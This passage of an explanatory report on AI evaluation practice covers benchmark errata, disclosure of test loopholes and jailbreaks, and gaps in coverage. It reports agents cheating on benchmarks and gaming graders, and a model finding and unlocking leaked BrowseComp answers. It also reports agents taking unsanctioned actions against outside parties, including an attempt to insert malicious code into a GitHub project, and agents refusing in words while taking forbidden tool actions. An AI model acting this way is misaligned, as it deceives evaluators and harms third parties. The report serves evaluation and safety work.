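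The other error was in the records of what agents did. The grader for a τ-bench task carries out the reference solution in the agent's environment to find out how the database should look at the end. The environment adds these steps to its list of actions, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution.

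This matters to anyone who studies agents' behaviour or trains new models on the records. To test how reliable the records were, Liu replayed the saved actions in those whose reference solution had at least two steps. The outcome matched the original grade in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

Liu reported both errors and the ungraded runs on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices, dated 5 October, to the leaderboard. The cost notice explains the double counting, warns that it varies between rows and says the team has not yet recalculated the costs. Another notice tells users to remove the grader's actions before treating the rest as the agent's, and warns that some of the grader's actions are in the middle of a record.

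These are good notices, and five weeks is a fast response, but the numbers and the archives were still unchanged on 3 November. There is a case for leaving the archives alone, since other researchers may have cited them and HAL had closed its code repository to further changes in July. Leaving the cost column uncorrected is harder to defend, because a reader who knows that some costs are double the true figure still needs to know which ones. The maintainers could add a corrected column beside the old one, using Liu's published calculation.

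The code that caused the false action records is also still in τ-bench, whose maintainers had not replied to Liu's report by 3 November. Other evaluators who save the same list will get false records mixed into it.

Liu had to issue a correction too, because the original report was based on a search for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. That search missed 73 runs in which the actions appeared only in the middle. Liu posted the correction on 2 November in the same public discussion as the original report, where people who had read the first version were most likely to see it.

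### Reaching people who already have the data

A notice on HAL's website can't reach someone who downloaded the records in August and never came back. It also does nothing for a reader who finds a doubled cost copied into a paper. Liu therefore proposes putting a machine-readable errata file inside the archive, with the known errors, the affected records and a rule for correcting them. The maintainers of HomeSafe-200 could include this entry:

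```
{
  "date": "2026-11-16",
  "versions": "1.0 onward",
  "records": "item 143",
  "error": "harmless request treated as dangerous",
  "rule": "also report the score without this item",
  "status": "item unchanged in version 1"
}
```

The program that opens the data can read this file first, so a researcher who has never visited the website still gets the warning. The program can then calculate the second score automatically, or stop until the user chooses how to treat the item.

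The rule has to be precise enough for a program to follow. A program couldn't follow "Remove the grader's actions" because the records don't show who took each action. A user who removed matching steps only from the end would leave the ones in the middle. HAL's errata file would have to list the position of every affected action in each record, and Liu's method can supply those positions.

A copy downloaded before the maintainers added the errata file won't contain it. The maintainers can reduce this problem by including an empty errata file in the first release, along with a permanent web address where the program checks for updates. HAL's maintainers could also add a warning to the script its website offers for opening its encrypted archives. They wouldn't have to change the archives, and the warning would reach everyone who downloads the script from then on.

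System cards have the same problem. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a changelog that ends on 10 February, so its readers cannot learn from it about the later corrections to HLE and BrowseComp. Both that copy and the version corrected in March have "February 2026" on the cover. A version number on the cover and a permanent link to the latest version would let readers check whether their copy is current.

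Numbers copied into other publications are the hardest to correct. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026), a critique of scientific publishing, likewise warns that people who cite a paper later may not notice its erratum. Maintainers can at least search for publications that quote a seriously wrong score and write to their authors. This is another reason to print the old value, which anyone can then search for.

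### What happens when publishers stay silent

The best counts of silent changes come from scientific journals. In 2024, the researcher René Aquarius noticed that a journal had altered a paper without telling readers. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024), Aquarius complained publicly and to the publisher, Elsevier, and the journal later issued a formal correction.

Aquarius and other volunteers later documented 131 articles with such "stealth corrections", all published between 2005 and 2024. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, February 2026) added 32 more, for a total of 163. Of the new cases, 19 involved the record of the editorial process, such as an editor's name or a date, and eight involved the content. Four concerned additional information, such as ethics and funding statements, and one concerned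 the authors.

All 19 changes to editorial records were at the publisher MDPI. In 16 of them, MDPI had moved articles out of special issues edited by one of the articles' authors. A directory of open-access journals can remove a journal if such articles make up too large a share of a special issue, and moving them lowers the share. MDPI disputes that this counts as a stealth correction, and Aquarius and colleagues found no recent cases at MDPI.

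In three other cases, Elsevier journals replaced an image without a notice. The journals retracted the articles 4 to 12 months after someone noticed the change, and readers had no formal warning in the meantime.

These counts are a minimum. The volunteers found cases by chance and by searching PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, so nobody can use the counts to estimate how often journals make silent changes. The counts are even less informative about AI evaluations, for which no comparable count seems to exist.

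Some notices are so vague that they are hardly better than none. *Academ-AI* (2024) documents articles that contained the phrase "Regenerate response", a ChatGPT button label that their authors had evidently copied along with the chatbot's output. One publisher deleted the phrase and added a statement that it had republished the article with "minor changes" that didn't affect the academic content. The publisher didn't say what it had changed, so readers have to accept its judgement that the changes were unimportant. One entry in the Fable 5 changelog is almost as vague. It reports a "minor error" in the description of a graph and identifies the graph, but not the error.

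Fear of embarrassment probably explains why some flaws go unreported. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* contrasts papers with software, where bugs are normal and each release fixes some. Scientists who admit an error in a published paper may damage their careers, so they have a reason to hide it. By this argument, frequent small errata are a healthy sign, and readers who punish a developer for a long changelog encourage other developers to hide their errors.

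Aquarius and colleagues want publishers to use systems that publicly log every change. Many benchmark maintainers already do something similar by keeping their code in public repositories that store every edit. That history makes a silent change easier to prove, but it doesn't replace an erratum, because readers have to suspect a change before they look for it.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of the most capable AI models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, a term the law doesn't define, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified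 frontier model.

Correcting a test score doesn't trigger either duty, because it doesn't change the framework or the model. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly left a wrong score from a weapons test on its website might break that rule, but the rule sets no deadline or format for a correction.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring a notice of a flaw. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting those risks, and a serious flaw in a safety test could do that. The update must include a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report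 changed. But signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may never see the changelog.

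## How can a known hazard be disclosed without spoiling the test or helping misuse?

An erratum for a wrong answer key can include everything the maintainers know. A loophole is harder to disclose, because details that help a reader recalculate a score also help an agent pass without the skill being tested. Some test materials, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards, are dangerous in themselves.

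### Who needs to know what

| Hazard | Who needs the details, and when | What everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| A defect that misleads readers, such as a loophole or a leaked answer | The maintainers at once, and other evaluators before they next run the test | A prompt warning and the effect on scores |
| Content that could help someone do harm, such as a working jailbreak | The model's developer, before anyone publishes | The general type of weakness |
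| A test that could damage machines or outside systems | Whoever is running it, immediately, then the owners of the affected systems | An account of what happened, once the test has stopped |

Publishing a single record can both spoil a test and help misuse. For example, the transcript of a successful run on a hacking test reveals the answer and may also teach someone to hack.

AISI followed roughly this order after its agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. Before publishing, it informed GitHub, where an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users involved. It then reported publicly that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Other evaluators needed this warning quickly because they also commonly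 gave agents open internet access, and they could act on it without knowing how each attack worked.

Researchers can find it hard to report dangerous content to the developer at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

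### Why a warning can spoil a test

Developers train models on text from the web, which may include material about a test. Anthropic found that about 150,000 published transcripts from a study of deceptive behaviour had entered Claude Opus 4's training data, without the instructions that explained the study's fictional setting. An early version of the model treated parts of the fiction as real. For instance, it referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company that was involved in the model's training in the fiction. Further training removed most of this behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on the study-related tests it had used on earlier models.

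Anthropic now puts canary strings in the transcripts it publishes. Developers can search for these distinctive markers to exclude such text from training, but the markers have no effect if a developer doesn't look for them.

A model might also learn to cheat from text that only discusses cheating. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that claimed Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but contained no demonstrations. In the largest model of one series, the rate of such behaviour rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents claiming the opposite lowered it to 3.5%. After another model received more realistic training, the most serious effects nearly vanished and the others became much weaker. The documents contained about 150 million tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence that a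 150-word notice would teach a model to cheat.

A more immediate danger is that an agent with internet access finds the notice of a hazard during the test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, found a protected copy of the answers online and used other public material to unlock all 1,266. An agent could use a plain description of a loophole much more easily than those protected answers.

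Saying nothing about a flaw also does harm. Readers continue to trust scores that include undeserved passes, and other evaluators continue to run the flawed test. As CAISI's *Background* points out, a loophole also effectively penalises models that respect the intent of their instructions. The AI company Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used had loopholes through which agents could find solutions. Poolside repaired its own copies and sent the fixes to the maintainers, which helps anyone who runs those benchmarks next. But it took all its scores from the repaired versions, so readers can't tell how much the loopholes would have raised them.

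Maintainers can avoid much of this conflict by announcing that a loophole exists, and how it affects scores, before they explain how it works. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, has a similar policy. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes four facts: who received the report, which product is affected, the date of the report, and the disclosure deadline 90 days later (Willis, 2025). It withholds technical details until that deadline. Willis calls the early notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notice is partly for companies that build on the flawed product and must pass the fix on to their own users. Evaluators with an old copy of a benchmark are in much the same position.

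In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) likes the pressure the new policy puts on companies but warns that an alert with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. Schneier adds that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Benchmark maintainers can indicate severity by giving the number of affected items and the scores with and without those items, but the conflict of interest is harder to remove.

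### How evaluators find and count loopholes

A count of affected items means little unless the search was thorough. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it built the system described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several AI models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, the original grade and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its decision and cites the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked every apparent case of successful cheating.

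CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much. People can dismiss false alarms, but they never see the cases that a reviewer misses.

Hamin and Edelman report the share of runs that succeeded by cheating. It was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up solutions in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds, because the system may have missed some cases.

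The share of runs that exploited a loophole can also understate how vulnerable a test is. CAISI's results for CVE-Bench cover only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same ones. If three of the 15 tasks have a loophole, a fifth of the test is unsound, even if fewer than one run in twenty exploited one. A later model that exploits all three could gain up to 20 percentage points. Maintainers should count affected tasks as well as affected runs.

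Evaluators should also define what they are counting. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands show its purpose, but includes attempts that the agent reversed or the software blocked. Its developers publish every attempt they found in the runs they audited. They also list 11 borderline cases they decided not to count, so that others can disagree. Publishing the attempts makes the count easy to check but also gives future agents a list of things to try, so it works best for loopholes the maintainers have already closed.

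### MLCommons' rules for dangerous material

Publishing a list of working jailbreaks would be much harder to justify. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops shared AI benchmarks, set out a more restrictive approach in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Each model receives 264 requests covering 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the "resilience gap".

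| What MLCommons publishes | What it keeps for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Each model's results by kind of harm and kind of attack |
| Results by kind of harm and kind of attack, pooled across models | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| The scoring rules and the stages of grading | The grading models, their instructions and their thresholds |
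| The grader's measured error rates | The models' replies, the human labels and the scoring records |

This is more open than MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which published results without naming the systems, so a buyer couldn't use the results to avoid a weak system.

Maple and colleagues think developers of affected models should learn in general terms how a safeguard failed, but should not see the test items. A developer who had the items could train a model to refuse those exact prompts without making it more robust. Publishing the attack prompts would also make misuse easier, and once they were online, nobody could easily establish that a model hadn't trained on them. The danger is greater with open-weight models because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

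Before releasing details of a weakness, MLCommons considers:

- how severe the weakness is
- whether the attack also works on other models
- how easily someone could use it on a large scale
- whether anyone can patch it
- what further harm could follow

For each kind of harm, it also assessed whether the damage could be reversed, whether the content has a lawful purpose, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether they lack information or physical materials. Because nobody can take back a published result, it judged everything by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

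These considerations don't always favour secrecy. MLCommons expects never to publish more than pooled results for weapons of mass destruction, because the need for specialist knowledge is a barrier to making them. But child sexual exploitation content has no lawful purpose, and child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future versions.

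MLCommons has not yet published each model's detailed results for all 11 kinds of harm because they aren't accurate enough. Its grader still makes too many mistakes and gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and the test has just 24 original requests for each kind of harm. At a member's suggestion, MLCommons decided to publish such results only with margins of error. Maintainers should say, as MLCommons did, when they are withholding a number because it is unreliable. Otherwise, readers may suspect them of hiding a bad result or protecting a dangerous secret.

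### Can anyone check restricted disclosure?

When disclosure is restricted, readers have to trust people who may want to play down a fault. Maintainers could find sixty flawed items, admit to six, and use security as an excuse for not showing the evidence. Even a careful evaluator has this problem. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability tests and knows of no successful cheating in the results. Readers have to take its word for this, and AISI acknowledges that its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

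One remedy is to let an independent reviewer see what the public can't. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should depend on such reviews instead of developers' own assurances. In the only review they describe so far, however, an MLCommons member organisation examined the attack code, and a member is not a complete outsider. AISI's plan to have METR review its July incident is better, although the two organisations were still working out the scope when AISI published its report. A reviewer should be free to publish its own findings and to say what it wasn't allowed to see. As another partial remedy, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of items and keeping the rest private.

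Readers can partly check a correction if they have the number of affected answers and the scores before and after. Anthropic corrected Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp after finding nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. The score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, a drop of 0.71 points, which matches nine of the test's 1,266 items.

The figures for a team of agents are off by one item. Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran 11 items, and the agents still solved five. The score should therefore have fallen by six items, or 0.47 points, but it fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, which corresponds to seven. One item hardly matters and there may be an innocent explanation, but anyone could find the discrepancy without knowing how the answers had leaked. However, this kind of check can't show whether Anthropic found every bad answer. The arithmetic could still have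 worked if it had overlooked another 20.

Maintainers can also commit to publishing the details by a set date. This makes delays visible, though it doesn't guarantee a timely repair. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed six flaws that were still unrepaired after their deadlines, the oldest reported in March. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which partly answers Schneier's concern about neutrality.

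Evaluators can also withhold details in a way that lets readers detect any later change. Anthropic (2026) does this for the software flaws its models find. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, each with a *hash*, a digital fingerprint of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but changing even one letter would produce a different hash. Anthropic adds the severity after it reports the flaw, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check the published details against the original hash.

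Benchmark maintainers could publish the hash of a sealed file that describes a loophole. The file should include a long random string. Without one, a file that listed only the numbers of six flawed items out of 200 would have about 82 billion possible versions, and a computer could try them all until it found the matching hash.

A hash proves only that the file hasn't changed, so maintainers could still hash a false or incomplete description. They should also have an outsider record the date. Anthropic takes the dates in its ledger from its own records and says some may be earlier than the hash.

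### A notice about six items

Suppose that LockPick-200, an invented public test of hacking skill, has 200 items, and its maintainers find a loophole in six of them. They could publish this notice:

> **20 November 2026: Six of the 200 items in version 2.1 have a loophole.** A fault in the grader lets an agent pass these items without the skill they are meant to test. Model A used the loophole on all six items, and Model B passed one of the six as intended. On all 200 items, A scores 65.0% and B scores 64.0%. Without the six, A scores 63.9% and B scores 65.5%, so B now leads. Removing the items changes no model's score by more than 3 percentage points. We will replace the six items. We will publish their item numbers and how the loophole works by 18 February 2027, even if the replacements aren't ready. Until then, evaluators who run the test can ask us for the details in confidence. Priya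 Nair, who has no other connection with the test, has examined the transcripts and confirmed the count. The hash of our full description is on the test's website. We have reviewed every pass by five models, but there may be loopholes that none of them found.

Readers can check that Model A went from 130 passes out of 200 to 124 out of 194, and Model B from 128 out of 200 to 127 out of 194. The maintainers dropped the six items for both models, which treats them alike. They could instead have counted only the undeserved passes as failures, which would have given A 62.0% and left B at 64.0%. CAISI allows either discarding affected runs or failing them, so maintainers have to state in the notice which method produced the second score.

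People who have tested other models can't calculate a second score without the item numbers. The maintainers could offer to calculate it for them, but they should limit how many sets of results each person can submit. Otherwise, someone could identify all six items by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the second score changes as it would for a sound item.

Anyone who wants to cheat can learn from the notice that the grader has a weakness. The maintainers could say only that there is a "scoring defect", but other evaluators would then find it harder to judge whether their own tests have the same problem.

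The promise to publish the method would be a mistake if the six items contained working jailbreaks or instructions for a real attack. Replacing the items would repair the test but leave the withheld material just as dangerous. The maintainers should instead commit to a date on which an outside reviewer will reconsider what they can safely publish.

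## How should a report state what was and was not tested?

A notice about a loophole concerns a test that someone ran. Readers also need to know about the tests nobody ran, and those rarely get a notice. An evaluation's *coverage* is the share of the relevant risks, items, runs, models and settings that it examined. A gap in each of these layers affects the conclusion differently:

| Layer | Example of a gap | Effect on the conclusion |
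|---|---|---|
| Risks and languages | All the harmful requests are in English | The score gives no evidence about other languages |
| Items | The evaluator ran only the text questions of an exam that also has images | The score may not hold for the whole exam |
| Runs | Half the runs never reached the grader | The true score could lie anywhere in a wide range |
| Models and versions | The developer tested an earlier version than the one it released | The conclusion depends on how alike the versions are |
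| Settings | The model's safeguards were on throughout | Refusals may hide a dangerous ability |

A missing result is hard to interpret because the developer may have skipped the test, or run it and left out the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for models whose files anyone can download. For weaknesses such as leaking hidden instructions, the developer ticks "Resistant", "Vulnerable" or "Not tested". Outside testers can also point out a developer's gaps. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI notes that Z.ai had reported no results on hacking benchmarks.

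### Risks and languages

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018. Of these, 165 are only in English, and 137 have code repositories that Solanke classes as stale. Solanke also finds that the best-known benchmarks cluster around familiar risks that are easy to measure, while newer or more specialised tests cover several risks that matter more in deployment. The clustering is a judgement rather than a count, but if it is right, a developer could run twenty safety benchmarks and mostly measure the same few risks. Solanke therefore recommends a coverage audit of any set of benchmarks used to support a claim about deployment, checking for overlapping tests, missing languages, poor maintenance and scores that aren't comparable.

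Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how well researchers already understand the risk:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, triggered in known ways (for example, a fixed list of jailbreaks) | 170 |
| New variants of known risks (for example, automatically altered jailbreaks) | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety risks | 5 |
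| Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

A good result on the 170 benchmarks in the top row shows that a model handles the dangers their builders thought of. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of what they leave out. For the other 138, readers have to work it out from the test items. Severity is also missing from 166 benchmarks because they rely mainly or wholly on pass rates, where a rude joke and a recipe for poison each count as one failure.

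How much a gap matters depends partly on how often people make the kind of request that wasn't tested. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a large collection of real chats. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also almost three times as common, so about one in 15,000 queries would be a hateful request that the model answers, compared with one in 90,000 for self-harm. (Two other rows of their table, for violence and sexual content, don't follow from the formula, apparently because two numbers were swapped.) Frequency is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, however. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, but a report that left out such requests would still have a serious gap.

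### Items and attempts

Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which items an evaluator used, or how many. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) notes that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on four network-hacking challenges and that it solved two. Even if those four were a random sample of such challenges, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

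Two evaluators can also use different items without knowing it. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (*Every Eval Ever*, 2026) reran 14 tests from the HELM leaderboard and compared their results with the official ones, item by item. On one test, the two runs had no items in common, although both used the same recipe. The data-preparation software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different examples.

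The number of attempts matters just as much. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability when its model had one attempt at each task, according to Stein-Perlman. DeepMind later recalculated the score with several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

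1 − (1 − p)^k

so a 15% chance becomes 73% after eight attempts. A malicious user who can recognise a working attack can keep trying, which makes the single-attempt score falsely reassuring. Stein-Perlman admits to having cherry-picked such examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

### Runs that never reached the grader

HAL stored ungraded runs as failures, and Liu worked out how this had distorted a comparison between HAL's general-purpose agent and Tool-Calling, the agent written for the benchmark. Liu used the nine models that HAL had run with both agents and the 41 of 50 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The general-purpose agent's published accuracy on these tasks was 0.30, 13 percentage points below Tool-Calling's. Readers of those figures would have concluded that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces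 its accuracy.

The graded fraction would have stopped that conclusion. Let p be the share of all runs that passed and u the share that the grader never saw. If every ungraded run was really a failure, the true pass rate is p, and if every one was really a success, it is p + u. So

p ≤ true pass rate ≤ p + u

The general agent passed 30% of its runs and another 49% were ungraded, so its true pass rate was between 30% and 79%. The Tool-Calling agent had only 2% of its runs ungraded, so its true pass rate was between about 43% and 45%. The general agent could therefore have been anywhere from 15 points worse to 36 points better, and it was impossible to tell from the published scores which agent did better.

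After Liu graded the missing runs, the general agent's pooled accuracy rose to 0.43, which closed the 13-point gap with Tool-Calling. Tool-Calling still scored higher with seven of the nine models (0.49 to 0.38 with o3, for example), but each model had so few runs that a gap of a few points may be chance.

Leaving out the ungraded runs would also have been a mistake, because whether the grader started depended on how the agent behaved, so the graded runs were not a fair sample. The general agent passed about 59% of the graded runs (0.30 ÷ 0.51) but only about 27% of the ungraded ones (0.13 ÷ 0.49). HAL's maintainers now describe the general agent's published scores as a lower bound, which is the correct reading of p.

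An evaluator who can't grade every missing run can grade a random sample of them. If 49% of runs were ungraded and 27 of 100 sampled runs passed, the estimate of the overall pass rate would be about 0.43, give or take 4 points, a much narrower range than the original 49 points.

The same method gives bounds for other layers. Suppose 60% of the harmful requests a chatbot receives are in English. If the developer tests only those and the model refuses 98% of them, its refusal rate across all languages could be anything from 59% to 99%.

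### Counting the missing runs

Evaluators seldom publish the number that these bounds require. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards* (a different Liu), audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None of them reports, beside the headline score, how many runs failed, crashed or never started. In 31 cases the software drops such runs without a visible count, in 11 it absorbs them into the score, and in 9 it records them somewhere less prominent. (The cases add up to 51 because one repository treats two groups of tests differently.)

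Dropping missing runs instead of counting them as failures can change a comparison. Masters and colleagues looked at two agents that used the same version of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks, while Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing fixes count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are left out. The larger figure seems fairer here, because producing a fix is the agent's job. But if a hosting company's server crashes, the evaluator should repeat the run. Readers can judge these decisions only if they know why each run is missing.

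Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish the full record of every run, together with a "drops manifest", a list of the runs and details that the score leaves out. If publishing the full record would expose private data or working attacks, evaluators can still publish a table of counts.

Medical researchers have long used something similar. A report of a clinical trial usually includes a diagram that shows how many patients the researchers assessed, enrolled, treated and included in the analysis, and why the others dropped out. An evaluator can do the same for runs. Here is an invented example for LockPick-200, the hacking test, with one run per item:

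| Stage | Model C | Model D | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | 200 | |
| Attempted | 200 | 190 | The budget ran out before D's last 10 items |
| Completed | 188 | 186 | The hosting company's server failed (12 for C, 4 for D) |
| Graded | 148 | 184 | The grader did not start (40 for C, 2 for D) |
| Excluded after grading | 4 | 4 | These items have a known loophole |
| Counted in the score | 144 | 180 | |
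| Passed | 90 | 99 | |

Model C leads Model D by 62.5% to 55.0% on the runs that count, but D leads by 50.5% to 45.9% if the missing runs on the 196 sound items are treated as failures. Depending on how the missing runs would have turned out, C's score could be anywhere from 46% to 72% and D's from 51% to 59%, so the evaluator shouldn't rank them yet. The table also shows that the grader's failure to start accounts for 40 of C's 52 missing runs, so the evaluator should repair that first.

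If each item has several runs, the table should give the number of runs and the number of items with no runs. Items that the evaluator left out because experts dispute the answer should have their own line.

### Models and versions

Developers often rely on an earlier model's results when they assess a new one. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. Relying on the earlier assessment is reasonable if the two models are alike, and it avoids repeating expensive tests. But an error in the Fable 5 assessment would carry over to Opus 5, so a report should state which conclusions come from new tests and which come from earlier assessments. METR's time-horizon revision needed a similar label because METR re-estimated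 only 14 of 33 models.

The timing of tests can also leave a gap in coverage. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside testers finished testing an OpenAI model after the company's staff were already using it widely. The results could inform the public release, but they came too late to help with any danger that had already arisen inside the company.

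The product may also differ from the model that was tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that few safety tests covered a whole agent instead of just the model inside it. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the index and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card.

A test that checks only what an agent writes can miss what it does with its tools. Masters and colleagues re-analysed records from GAP, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. GAP originally measured whether the agent's written reply was safe. Of 4,855 replies that passed, 1,002 (20.6%) accompanied a forbidden action, such as calling a tool the agent should not have used. In 997 of those cases, the agent had visibly refused the request.

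### With and without safeguards

On a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that can't, unless the grader counts refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and refuses another 30%. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 40%, but it might answer up to 70% correctly for someone who got past its safeguards.

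Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test a model before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. The earlier test shows how much harm the model could do if someone used a jailbreak, retrained it or stole its files. The later test shows whether the safeguards work. A developer that runs only the later test may also mistake a model's lack of knowledge for safe behaviour. If a weak model gives no useful help with a weapon, its safeguards may not have been properly tested, and they could fail in a more capable successor.

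The researchers illustrated this with four models. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make:

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
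| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Compliance alone would group o1 with Claude and Gemini, while knowledge alone would group it with GPT-4o. Together, the two results show that o1's safety depended heavily on its safeguards, and therefore on OpenAI keeping the model's files secure. Bowen and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They had no access to the models from before safeguards were added, and the mild questions are only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

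When Bowen and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards and for versions that seldom refuse. Anthropic had published results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refuse, and Google only for safeguarded versions of Gemini 1.5. Practice has since improved. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), all three companies now test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse. A developer may worry that publishing a high score would advertise its model to criminals. Bowen and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, a statement of whether the model crossed a danger threshold that the developer had set in advance.

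Even with its safeguards off, a model shows what it can do only if testers give it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time, which evaluators call *elicitation*. Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests on which Meta's model scored 5%. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, performance rose to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

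### What company reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | The number of items, and how the graders worked |
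| Elicitation | The exact model version, and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or why there is no comparison with them |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, and what result would have overturned it |

A single test never has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a test with human graders doesn't have to meet the three criteria for automated grading.

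In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. For any one test, the Claude 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

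Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, so each company could improve a lot by copying the others. None met the remaining seven. In particular, no company gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

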